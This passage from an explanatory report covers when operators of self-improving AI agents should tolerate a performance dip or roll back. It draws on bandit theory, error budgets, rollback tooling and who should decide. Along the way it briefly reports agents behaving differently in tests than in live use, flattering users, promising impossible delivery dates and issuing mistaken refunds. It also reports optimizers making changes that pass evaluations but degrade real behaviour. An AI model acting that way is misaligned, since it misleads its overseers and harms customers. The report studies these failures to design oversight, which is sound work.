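- The statistical tests could produce up to 5% false positives in the worst case, so noise alone might explain the 4.4%.
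- A longer curve might show that some of the apparent lasting declines were temporary.
- Each point on a curve is a separate model trained on more data, not one agent changing over time.

The share of irregular curves also varied widely by type of learner. Only 1.5% of decision tree curves were irregular in any of the ways the researchers tested, compared with 58.1% for one kind of support vector machine. A company's own record with similar updates is therefore likely to be a better guide than any general rate.

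Bergsma and colleagues found that training curves were much easier to compare when they came from similar runs. Under the usual settings, the curves crossed when they varied the batch size (the amount of data in each update). When they also adjusted another setting to keep the curves the same shape, the ranking held throughout training, and they could identify the best batch size after about a quarter of the run.

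Another experiment tested ways to choose the best setting for a 1.7-billion-parameter model before training finished. Picking the setting that was performing best partway through failed, but a forecast based on smaller models identified one almost as good as the best after 30% of the training. For a 3.3-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough. Operators should likewise compare a dip with earlier dips from the same kind of change, rather than with the agent's overall record.

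Simple formulas are especially bad at predicting recovery. Isik and colleagues forecast a model's error with

*f*(*D*) = *E* + *A*/*D*^*α*

where *D* is the share of training completed, *E* is the level that the error approaches, and *A* and *α* set the size and speed of the change. With a positive *α*, this curve can rise or fall, but it can't do one and then the other. If an operator fits it to the first half of a dip, it will predict that the agent keeps getting worse and then levels off. It would make that prediction whether or not the agent was going to recover.

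Yan and colleagues fitted a similar formula to their curves, and the typical squared error was over ten times larger for curves that got worse at some point. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) describes a more flexible predictor, a neural network that predicts a language model's final performance from a few early steps, including cases where poor training data make the model steadily worse.

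The start of a training run is often its least informative part. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to language models' scores, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Its forecasts were more stable when they excluded roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours. A slow start is therefore normal in this kind of training, and an operator who extended the first few points in a straight line would underestimate the model's later scores.

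Agents that rewrite themselves may be even harder to forecast, because a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

### When the rules change without warning

An agent can also get worse because its knowledge has gone out of date, and it may not notice. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover from this. In each of 256 simulated jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing, an agent had to work out a hidden rule. In one job, as a factory supervisor, it chose whether to leave a work order alone, move it within its production line, pay for overtime or send it to another line.

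The agent made decisions on 12 batches of eight cases. Each case had eight measurements, but only three mattered. Before each batch, the agent could test up to 16 cases of its own and see how well each action would have worked. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changed without warning. A new measurement replaced one of the three, and another began to have the opposite effect.

Eight models were scored on a scale from 0% for random choices to 100% for perfect ones. Six did clearly better than chance before the change, but their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch. They partly recovered, but in the last two batches all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

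The table covers the five models with the highest overall scores. *Retests* are cases that a model tested both before and after the change. The recognition score measures how accurately a model identified what had changed, with penalties for both missed changes and false ones.

| Model | Overall score | Retests per job | Recognition of the change | Jobs where it described the same rule before and after |
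|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 10.3 | 63.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 7.0 | 47.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 16.0 | 44.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 5.5 | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 0.7 | 10.0% | 65.6% |

Across all eight models, the agents gave the same description of the rule before and after the change in 36.3% of jobs. They noticed 33.5% of the changes that made a different measurement matter, but 10.8% of those that reversed the effect of a familiar one.

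In one factory job, GPT-6 Sol believed that a rising production rate called for a milder response. After the rule changed, it tested two cases that differed only in this measurement. The results showed that a rising rate now favoured a stronger response, but the model kept its old belief to the end.

Retesting old cases was a modest sign that an agent would recognise the change. Among jobs done by the same model, the correlation between the number of retests and recognition was 0.37. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash retested the most but recognised the change less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so how well a model interprets the results also matters.

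When Wang, Lai and colleagues required agents to run tests before every batch, seven models tested an average of 63 different cases per job instead of 43, but their scores fell by an average of 1.4 points, which could be chance. When the agents could instead keep seeing past cases and the results of their decisions, their scores rose by an average of 10.3 points. The researchers conclude that the agents probably chose uninformative tests, although they did not measure test quality directly.

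The results give operators reason not to assume that an agent will adapt if left alone. A frozen reference version would also have performed worse, so a rollback would not have helped, and the agent needed better evidence about the new rule.

The experiment doesn't show that the decline was permanent. The agents had only 40 to 56 more cases after the change, and they learned only within a single job, without lasting updates to their weights or harness. The changes were also deliberately disruptive. A live agent with thousands of conversations might recover eventually, though its customers would be worse off until then.

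### What the checks can miss

Some serious failures are too rare to show up as a trend. If an agent completes 2,000 probe tasks without one, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, the large shop's agent would fail seriously 15 times a week. None of the five checks would reliably detect this, and a recovery in the average success rate wouldn't make up for a customer's stolen money or lost records.

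Operators also need to examine what the agent did during the dip. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that lose sight of their goal during a task. If the agent has only read information and the cause was a passing mistake, restoring an earlier point in its work is enough. If the cause is still there, such as a misleading document in a mailbox, the agent may repeat the mistake unless it remembers what went wrong. If it has sent money or deleted messages, restoring the agent does not undo those actions. Some can't be reversed, so the dip can do lasting harm even if the agent recovers fully.

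The checks with frozen copies are also reliable only if an agent behaves the same way in tests as in live use. A capable model might detect differences between simulated and real customers or tools, and behave differently as a result. To check for this, operators can compare the frozen copy's results with live conversations in which the agent wasn't experimenting. If the copy does much better on similar requests, the test is misleading.

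Testing can also change the agent. Wang, Lai and colleagues asked their agents to describe the rule partway through each job, then removed the exchange from what the agents could see later so that it wouldn't prompt them to think again. Operators should keep test records out of a live agent's memory for the same reason.

The hardest problem is finding past dips to learn from, because after a rollback no one can observe whether the agent would have recovered on its own. Suppose a company has recorded 100 dips. It rolled back 60 and left 40 alone, of which 30 recovered. The recovery rate among those 40 is 75%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 60 would have recovered without a rollback.

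The operators probably rolled back the versions whose dips looked worst, so the 75% is likely too optimistic for the next bad dip. They could get a fairer estimate by letting a random sample of withdrawn versions continue in a sandbox. That would work best for agents that can learn without real customers.

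## How long should a dip be allowed to run?

Even after careful checks, operators can rarely be sure that a dip will end. They can, however, set an *exploration budget* in advance, which is the total loss against the reference version that they will accept in order to explore. When the budget runs out, they stop the trial, however promising it looks.

### A floor under total performance

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turned this idea into an exact rule. A *bandit problem* is the kind of repeated choice among options with unknown rewards described earlier. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any point. The current website, or in an agent's case the reference version, is an option with a known average reward, *μ*₀. After every task *t*, the algorithm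 must satisfy

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − *α*) × *μ*₀ × *t*

where *α* is the share of the reference version's reward that the company is willing to give up.

Suppose the reference version succeeds on 80% of tasks, *α* is 0.05, and the trial covers 10,000 tasks. The reference version alone would succeed on 8,000. The floor is 95% of that, or 7,600, so the trial can lose up to 400 successes. A variant that succeeds on 60% of tasks has 0.2 fewer successes per task than the reference version, so it can handle 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks.

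The variant can't handle the *first* 2,000 tasks, though, because the agent would then have 1,200 successes, below the floor of 1,520. Since the rule applies at every point, the agent has to build up a margin above the floor before it uses the variant. Each task the reference version handles adds 0.04 to that margin (0.80 − 0.76), and each task the variant handles subtracts 0.16, so the agent needs four reference tasks to offset each variant task.

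In practice, nobody knows the variant's success rate in advance. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB ("upper confidence bound"), handles this in four steps before each task.

1. It calculates a range of plausible success rates for each option from the results so far.
2. It picks the option whose range reaches highest. An option with few results has a wide range, so the algorithm tends to try it.
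3. It works out a pessimistic total by counting every trial of a variant, including the proposed one, at the bottom of that variant's range.
4. If the pessimistic total still meets the floor, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the reference version.

An untested variant might fail every time, so the bottom of its range is zero. In the example, the reference version has to handle 19 tasks before the variant can try one. As results narrow the range, trials can become more frequent.

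If the variant's true success rate is 60%, the algorithm soon drops it. The top of the variant's range would fall below 80% after about 245 trials, according to one of the study's formulas, adapted to tasks that either succeed or fail. Running those trials without going below the floor would take about 2,450 tasks.

That is sensible if the variant will stay at 60%. But the theory assumes that each option's average reward never changes, and an exploratory dip matters only because the variant may improve. Operators can use the budget from this work, but they need another way to decide whether to give a lagging version more trials.

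### What caution costs

A simpler algorithm, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, uses only the reference version until it has saved enough to cover the worst losses that exploration could cause. If those losses could reach 400 successes, the agent would handle 10,000 tasks before trying anything new. In the worst case, BudgetFirst multiplies regret (the total shortfall against the best option) by a factor on the order of 1/(*αμ*₀), which is 25 in the example.

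Conservative UCB mixes exploration with safe actions that build up its allowance for losses, so caution adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. In the worst case, the added regret is proportional to 1/(*αμ*₀), so halving the permitted loss *α* roughly doubles it. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to tasks that differ from one another, as a support agent's do. It proves that the total reward lost to caution stays below a fixed amount however long the agent runs. The proof assumes that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the task and the action, which is a strong simplification for an agent that writes free text.

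Much of the delay comes from pessimistic estimates rather than the floor itself. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a choice among ten options with *α* set at 0.05. When the algorithm checked the floor using the options' true success rates, it did almost as well as one with no floor.

Operators of a real system don't know the true rates, but they have a record of how often it succeeded. Garcelon and colleagues therefore replaced the pessimistic total with the number of successes achieved, minus a margin for luck, which cut regret by 43%. They also let the algorithm try other options that met the floor when its first choice did not, and the two changes together cut regret by more than half. Each figure is the smallest improvement across 70 simulated problems. Operators do better to measure the total loss directly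 than to add up a worst case for each change.

### Checking only at intervals

A manager is more likely to review an agent every few weeks than after every task. Garcelon and colleagues also studied a floor that applies only at regular checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the agent can try something new as long as it could then use the reference version until the next checkpoint and still meet the floor.

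With a single checkpoint after 10,000 tasks, the 60% variant could handle the first 2,000. The reference version would handle the other 8,000, for a total of 1,200 + 6,400 = 7,600, which exactly meets the floor. The agent learns sooner this way, and in the experiments regret fell as checkpoints became rarer. But at the small online shop, with its 200 conversations a week, customers would be served by the 60% variant for ten weeks in a row. A checkpoint every four weeks would limit the variant's first run to 160 conversations, or less than a week.

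The agent has this extra freedom only if it knows when the checkpoints will come. If a manager might check at any moment, the agent has to stay above the floor the whole time.

### When the reference version inherits the damage

All of these rules assume that the reference version performs as well after a bad trial as it did before. This may be false when an agent's actions change the conditions it faces later. Suppose the shop's agent promises impossible delivery dates for a week. The following week, angry customers write in, and the reference version does worse with them than it would with ordinary customers. Although the reference version is the safe option, running it doesn't rebuild the budget as the operators expected.

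Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the floor to this harder case, where an action can look safe by its immediate result and still lead to a situation from which even the reference version struggles to recover. Their algorithm therefore judges a way of behaving over many steps. It estimates how each action changes the situation, makes a pessimistic forecast of the total reward, and adopts the new behaviour only if the forecast meets the floor.

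The study's main guarantee depends on the assumption that an agent will eventually return to every possible situation, however it behaves, so nothing is permanent. That assumption fails when a customer closes an account in disgust or a record is deleted. The mathematics of exploration budgets therefore covers only losses that an agent can make up later, and operators need separate protection against permanent ones.

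### Error budgets in software operations

Software companies have used a similar idea for years. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains how its site reliability teams, which keep large online services running, decide when a service is stable enough for new releases. They set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an *error budget*. Releases continue while budget remains. When it is nearly gone, teams can slow releases or roll them back.

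*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an error budget policy for an imaginary game service at Google. A service that gets a million requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% target is allowed 1,000 errors. If it exceeds that budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation, even if plenty of the budget remains.

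The four-week window corrects a weakness in the bandit rule, which lets an agent build up an unlimited allowance for poor performance. After 50 weeks at the reference version's level, the example agent could run the 60% variant on all its traffic for twelve and a half weeks before it reached the floor. The previous year's performance would do little for customers served during those weeks. If the same 5% limit applied to every four-week period, the agent could run the variant on all its traffic for less than six days.

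World drift also affects the two budgets differently. An error budget measures a service against a fixed target, so a network failure uses it up even if the latest release has no faults. Google accepts this because everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service running. An exploration budget measures the agent against the reference version on the same kind of traffic, so a week of hard questions that lowers both success rates equally uses up almost none of it. Operators of a self-improving agent probably need both budgets, because the comparison with the reference version shows whether the agent is at fault, while the fixed target shows when the success rate is too low for customers, whatever the cause.

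Unexplained losses call for more caution than explained ones. Google Cloud describes a service that fails half its requests for an hour with no obvious cause. If engineers still can't find the cause after a week, they pause new features until the failure drops out of the 30-day measurement period. An agent's operators could likewise halt a trial whose losses are within budget but come from tasks it shouldn't affect.

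### When waiting is worth the cost

A budget limits the loss, but it would be wasteful to spend all of it on a version with little chance of recovering. Suppose that keeping a version live until the end of its trial would cost another 100 successes, and that recovery would later bring 1,000 more than the reference version would achieve. If *p* is the chance of recovery, waiting pays when

*p* × 1,000 > 100

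which means when *p* is above 10%. Past losses don't enter into this calculation because a rollback wouldn't recover them, though they still count towards the budget.

The gain depends on how long the improved version will stay in use. At the small shop, a five-point dip loses ten successes a week, so ten weeks of waiting loses 100. If the version then beats the reference version by four points, it gains eight successes a week and needs 125 weeks to gain 1,000. If the shop expects to replace the agent 50 weeks later, the gain is only 400, and waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of recovery exceeds 25%.

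Operators don't have to commit to the whole wait at once. Suppose they check after two weeks, when the dip has cost 20 successes. A version that is going to recover always looks better by then, but so does one in four of those that won't. The operators stop if they see no improvement. Waiting now pays when

*p* × 1,000 > 20 + 80 × [*p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*)]

or when *p* is above about 4%. A single check has cut the required chance by more than half, because most hopeless versions no longer use up the full 100. The benefit depends on how well early results predict later ones, and for agents nobody has measured that well.

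The answer can change completely if the version can keep learning away from users. Operators can then choose whether it recovers in a sandbox or while giving customers worse service. The table assumes that sandbox training adds no cost or delay.

| Chance of recovery if live | Chance of recovery in a sandbox | Expected gain from staying live | Expected gain from the sandbox | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
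| 8% | 0% | −20 | 0 | Roll back |
| 40% | 0% | 300 | 0 | Stay live |
| 40% | 10% | 300 | 100 | Stay live |
| 40% | 35% | 300 | 350 | Sandbox |

In the last row, the chance of recovery is four times the 10% threshold, but staying live is the wrong choice. Live traffic has to *raise* the chance of recovery by more than ten percentage points to justify keeping the agent live. It may well do that for an agent like Composer, which learns from users' reactions. It would probably add little for the self-modifying coding agents, which learned from test tasks.

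An agent can also learn from records of earlier conversations if they are varied enough. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, point out that companies often follow their usual policy for, say, 95% of traffic and choose at random for the rest, and show that this can waste information.

In one of Zhu and Kveton's examples, the usual policy chooses three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and any replacement must earn at least 80% as much, however good or bad each action turns out to be. Within that limit, adding random choices can raise the rarest action's share to at most 20.5%. Their method takes a fifth of each action's traffic and gives it to the actions with the smallest shares, so the split becomes 26%, 26% and 48%. Both approaches meet the 80% requirement, but theirs collects over a quarter more data on the rarest action. A support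 agent would get less from such records than an advertising system would, because the records don't show how a customer would have answered a different question.

The waiting calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and people who have worked on a version for months may overestimate its chances. A large enough potential gain can also justify waiting even when recovery is very unlikely. If recovery would bring 10,000 successes, waiting is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, and no operator can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. The budget should therefore set the outer limit, regardless of the calculation's result.

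### Harm that a good average can't excuse

A 5% limit on the total loss would allow an agent to fail every task from one customer in twenty. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 tasks come from customers who write in Polish. The reference version succeeds on 400 of them, and the new version on none. If nothing else changes, total successes fall from 8,000 to 7,600, a loss of exactly 5%.

A separate budget for each group would prevent this. With the same 5% limit, the Polish-speaking customers could lose at most 20 successes, which would allow about 100 tasks with the 60% variant. But small groups give noisy results. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is 1.8 points, so a loss of 20 successes, or four points, is barely distinguishable from chance. Smaller groups would need longer periods or people to review individual cases.

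The severity of failures matters as well as their number. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Even if both cause the same number of errors, the second could destroy users' trust, and Google considers it reasonable to shut down the whole service while engineers fix it.

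A separate limit on severe failures prevents routine successes from offsetting them, which could still happen if severe failures were only given a heavier weight. If a leaked address counted as 500 failed answers, for example, 501 extra successes would make up for it, and a busy agent could achieve that in an afternoon. In Google's *Example SLO Document*, which sets targets for an imaginary service, each objective has its own error budget, and the team must act when any one of them runs out. An agent's operators could likewise set separate limits for privacy breaches, mistaken payments and lost records, each so low that a single confirmed case stops the trial.

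Stopping a dip after the first case of harm still leaves one person harmed, so it is safer not to let an agent take irreversible actions during a dip.

### What a rollback restores

Operators need to decide in advance which version they would return to if something went wrong. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, recommends designating a known-good version for this purpose. The previous version is a poor default because it may have gone live only an hour earlier, too recently to have proved stable. If an agent changes every five hours, its previous version may also contain most of the same damage.

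AWS also recommends that a rollback take less than five minutes and that teams rehearse it every quarter, because a procedure that nobody has run for six months may no longer work. These are a vendor's recommendations, not experimental findings. By comparison, OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its flattering model.

Reverting the agent doesn't undo the effects of its past actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. The examples here come from the online shop.

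| Kind of action | Example | What operators can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing outside the agent) | Look up an order | Nothing needs undoing |
| Reversible | Add a label to a customer's record | Remove the label |
| Compensable | Email a wrong delivery date | Send a correction, which the customer may not read in time |
| Irreversible | Delete the only copy of a complaint | Nothing brings it back |

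Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their instructions while an agent is working, but the same limits apply to a bad version of the agent. How hard it is to undo an agent's work depends on its tools, so developers can make this easier by giving it tools whose actions can be reversed, or by delaying irreversible steps. For example, a shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it.

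Memory is easier to restore than the outside world, but restoring it still takes preparation. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's entire memory every time the agent writes to it, so operators can return to any earlier state. Deleting one bad note is less reliable because the agent may have copied the error into a summary or a skill, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that deletion often misses such copies. If the lesson is stored in the model's weights, operators can reload an earlier saved model, but they can't simply delete that one lesson.

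Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even fewer dealt with actions outside the agent, such as payments. Most systems also don't record which stored note led to which action. Without that record, a shop that discovers a false note about refund deadlines can delete it but can't tell which customers received the wrong answer.

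A change to the harness may also be hard to reverse cleanly. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to simulated harnesses for 600 tasks, along with instructions for undoing each one. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 (41%) failed a test of whether their undo instructions worked from a range of starting conditions.

One reason is that a change can destroy the information needed to reverse it. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system can't restore the old value unless it recorded it first. The order of steps also matters when a change affects several parts of the harness. The original undo commands could handle only 48 of the 197 failures, even when a program with full information wrote the instructions. Adding commands for files, network connections and ordered sequences raised that to 191. It is therefore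 better to test the undo before a change goes live, when a failure does no harm.

The old version may also have stopped working. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, software blogger paddo (2026) gives the example of a new version that deletes a database column the old one still reads. The usual precaution is to add the new column first and keep the old one until nobody will need to roll back. An old version's knowledge can also go out of date. Operators should therefore test their known-good version on current tasks periodically, and replace it when a newer version has proved reliable.

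Operators can roll back an agent without losing everything it learned. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes agents that return to an earlier point in a task with a note about what went wrong, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its surroundings while keeping information from the failed attempt. Both systems work within a single task, but operators could save lessons from a failed trial lasting weeks in the same way. They would have to check the lessons first, because a false one might have caused the failure.

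### Choosing something less than a rollback

A full rollback removes good changes along with bad ones, and operators often have narrower options.

| Response | What it stops | What remains | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | Everything the new version does differently | Effects outside the agent and any outdated knowledge | The damage is widespread or nobody can explain it |
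| Freeze learning | Further changes to the agent | The present loss | The cause is unclear and the loss is tolerable |
| Revert one component | The fault in that component | All other changes | The operators have found the cause |
| Narrow permissions | The most dangerous actions | Poor results on other tasks | Severe harm is possible |
| Move the version to a sandbox | Harm to users | The chance of recovery, if it can learn there | The version is promising but too costly to keep live |

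These judgments follow from how each response works. Nobody appears to have compared all five on a live agent.

Freezing is quick and easy to reverse, so it suits the hours in which operators are still looking for the cause. It would have stopped Composer's editing rate from falling further, but it would not have restored it. Freezing also stops the learning an agent needs to recover from an exploratory dip, so a long freeze makes a temporary loss persist.

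Reverting one component keeps more of what the agent has learned, but it can create a combination that nobody has tested. If the agent wrote its memory notes while following a new prompt, those notes may make little sense with the old prompt. OpenAI's update showed that changes that look good separately can fail together, and removing them separately could cause failures too. The mixed version needs its own tests before it goes live.

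Operators can narrow an agent's permissions before they find the cause of a dip. If the shop's agent might be issuing mistaken refunds, they can quickly, within minutes, start requiring a person to approve each refund, and then investigate. Customers wait longer for refunds, but the agent can keep answering other questions and learning from them.

After any rollback, operators can move the withdrawn version to a sandbox, since keeping a copy takes few resources, as the archives of the self-modifying coding agents showed. The copy needs to include the agent's memory, settings and training state as well as its weights, or it won't be the same agent when learning resumes.

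The larger shop from the previous section could combine several of these responses. In week three, its agent resolved 74% of conversations and the reference version resolved 78%. With a 5% limit on each week's loss, the floor is 74.1%, so the agent is just below it. One of the four percentage points it lost comes from the false delivery promises. If notes in the agent's memory led to these promises, the operators can remove the notes, correct the reward that encouraged them and write to the affected customers. That would bring the agent to about 75%, above the floor, and the refund trial could continue.

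But customers with refund requests would then bear all of the remaining loss, with 55% of their requests resolved instead of 70%. A 5% limit for that group would put its floor at 66.5% and end the trial. To continue, the operators would have to openly accept a much larger loss for those customers or give the new approach fewer of their requests. Trying it on one refund request in nine, instead of one in two, would keep the group just above its floor, but the agent would take more than four times as long to make the same number of attempts.

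## Who decides to roll back, and who should?

An exploration budget limits how much a trial can lose, but someone still has to stop the trial when the budget runs out and judge the cases that no limit covers. The possible deciders have different evidence and different things to lose. The best arrangement is probably for software to stop the agent at limits agreed in advance and for people to decide everything short of those limits. Whoever proposed a change should control neither the limits nor the tests.

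### Seven possible deciders

| Decider | What they see | How fast they can act | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Only the measures that someone connected to it | Seconds to minutes, given enough traffic | Nothing |
| Engineer on call | Alerts, error logs and recent changes | Minutes to hours | Blame for an outage, little credit if a dip pays off |
| Product owner | The purpose of the trial, sales and usage figures | Hours to days | Credit for a successful launch, embarrassment over a withdrawn one |
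| Safety team | Incident reports and tests for rare harms | Hours to weeks | Blame for harm it missed, little gain from a launch |
| Customer | Their own results | At once, if they can switch version or supplier | The loss itself, and perhaps none of the later gain |
| Regulator | Companies' reports and public complaints | Weeks to months | Blame for allowing harm or for blocking useful products |
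| The agent | Its own transcripts and whatever else it can read | Seconds | Whatever its reward depends on |

These entries are rough judgments, but they suggest that the engineer on call will tend to roll back too soon and the product owner too late. An engineer who gets an alert at night may not know that the owner expected a dip, and restoring the old version makes the alert stop. The owner knows about the forecast but may have spent months on the new version. If they write down the budget and the forecast before the launch, they can both apply the same standard.

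Customers sometimes notice a fault first, as they did with Claude Code, but their reactions may start to arrive later. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. The feedback would be clearer, because users would judge a finished result, but a bad version would have more time to do harm before anyone complained.

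The agent has the most detailed view of its own work but is a poor judge of it. Cao and colleagues found that agents can be much better at repairing their faults than at noticing them, so an agent can help with repairs, but something else should watch for faults.

### Who approves changes today

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises against letting agents change themselves while they work. *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends that changes be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". AWS accepts that changing an agent at runtime gives faster feedback. But the feedback is noisy and can make the agent behave worse, and a bad automatic update reaches every copy in service. AWS instead recommends collecting feedback continuously, testing new prompts offline when performance declines, and releasing the best one gradually.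 It offers no experiments to support this advice, though Shao and colleagues' refund-granting support agent is an example of the danger.

Despite its five-hour cycle, Cursor also validates changes before deployment. It trains each new version of Composer separately and tests it before release, rather than letting Composer rewrite itself during a user's session. Neither company describes a person who approves each change. Jackson and colleagues write only that Cursor deploys a version if its test results are good.

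AWS's rule would be harder on a memory method such as ReasoningBank, because each new note changes the agent's behaviour before anyone has tested it.

Microsoft does require a person's approval. Its Foundry platform includes an optimizer that reads records of an agent's work, proposes changes to its instructions, skills, tool descriptions or choice of model, and ranks the results. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), the optimizer was still in preview in November 2026. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* advises against using it for live products.

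The developer who runs the agent approves changes to it. In Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements*, published on 23 November 2026, the optimizer proposes changes that developers can inspect, compare with the current agent, and adopt or reject. Keeping the current agent is a valid outcome. A more automated workflow that Microsoft described earlier that month can start on a schedule or after an alert. People check the labels on the test cases, the optimizer searches for a better configuration, and the system sends the chosen change to an engineer for review. The change must then pass tests that the optimizer did not use.

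Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* uses the example of an agent that approves business trips to explain why human review is needed. The agent approved a $4,800 trip without checking the department's budget. A new rule about costs fixed that case, but the agent then began referring emergency trips to a manager, even though it had handled them well before. Rewording the rule fixed the emergency trips but broke two other cases. Microsoft has also seen its optimizer propose changes that passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on requests outside it.

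Approving a change before release may be too late to prevent harm. Microsoft warns that the optimizer runs the agent's real tools when it tests a candidate, so a test can alter a live database even if the developer later rejects the candidate. Someone therefore has to approve the test's access to tools before the test begins.

Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* says that approving every change by hand can work well for one or two agents, but that at 10 to 100 agents, "governed autonomy becomes a must". Salesforce sells agents to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it gives no data for the threshold. Still, if a company has 100 agents, each with one proposed change a week, and a careful review takes two hours, it needs five full-time reviewers.

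A review is also more useful when the reviewer can read what changed. An engineer can compare two versions of a prompt and notice that a new sentence forbids something useful. Model weights are billions of numbers, so a reviewer of a new Composer version would have little to go on except the test results that the automatic check already uses. Human approval therefore adds most when the harness changes. When the weights change, people can contribute more by choosing the tests and trying the new version themselves than by approving it.

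### The case for automatic rollback

An automatic trigger works at night, and its decision isn't affected by anyone's wish to defend a launch. The benefit of its speed depends on traffic. Suppose a faulty version fails on an extra 10% of tasks. A product that handles a million tasks a day would have 69 extra failures a minute. A trigger that takes five minutes would let through about 350, and an engineer who responds after half an hour would let through about 2,100. If nobody looked until the next morning, twelve hours later, there would be 50,000. At the small online shop, which has 200 conversations a week, the same twelve hours would add one or two failures.

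Automatic rollback also keeps people from explaining away bad results, because it follows a fixed rule. But a rule can't act on a fault that nobody measures, so an automatic trigger would probably have left in place the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users.

Rollback triggers can also fire when an apparent loss is only noise, or respond to world drift by restoring an older version that copes even worse. Running the reference version alongside the current one prevents most of these errors if there is enough traffic.

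An automatic rollback can also hide a fault by repeatedly undoing its effects, as it might have done with Composer's falling editing rate. A sensible rule is to stop learning after a second rollback for the same reason until someone finds the cause.

A trading failure at Knight Capital, a US firm, shows the danger of both slow human responses and hasty rollbacks. In August 2012, the firm installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and an obsolete function on the eighth began flooding the market with orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began sending faulty orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

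An automatic loss limit would have stopped Knight's trading early, while an automatic return to the old code would have made things worse. Knight's software did not learn, but stopping a learning agent or handing its work to people is likewise safer than switching to a version that nobody has tested under current conditions.

### What human judgment adds

People can act on harm that no measure covers. In a sample results table in its documentation, Microsoft marks as best a candidate that raised the agent's average score from 0.76 to 0.80, even though the share of individual checks the agent passed fell from 83% to 80%. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that a gain of 0.03 to 0.10 is worth deploying, so a rule based on the average would accept the change. A person could look at which checks the agent now fails, and would probably reject the change if one of them protected customers' money.

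Human judgment also leaves room for dips that later gains outweigh. If a drop in watch time had automatically triggered a rollback, YouTube's experiment with ranking low-quality videos lower would have ended before the gain appeared. The owner of a trial can know why an early loss is likely and what later gain to expect.

But people can be slow to recognise a fault, as Anthropic was with Claude Code. They can also favour their own projects, and after many false alarms they may stop trusting alerts.

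One way to combine the strengths of software and people is to make a trial easier to stop than to extend. Several people should each be able to stop it alone, but extending it beyond its agreed limits should require approval from someone with no stake in the launch.

| Situation | Who acts | Who can allow the trial to continue |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed case of severe harm | The trigger, or anyone who sees it, stops the trial | The safety team |
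| The exploration budget runs out | The trigger returns traffic to a tested version | Someone outside the product team |
| An unexplained loss within the budget | The engineer on call freezes learning | The product owner, once the cause is clear |
| A loss that matches the forecast | The product owner lets the trial run | No further approval needed, but the safety team can stop it |
| No measured loss, but testers or customers report a problem | The safety team investigates and can pause the trial | The safety team and the product owner together |

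Nobody appears to have compared this arrangement with others on live agents. It will end some promising trials early, but that mistake is usually easier to correct than letting real degradation continue, unless the agent can learn only from real users.

### Why the proposer should not control the test

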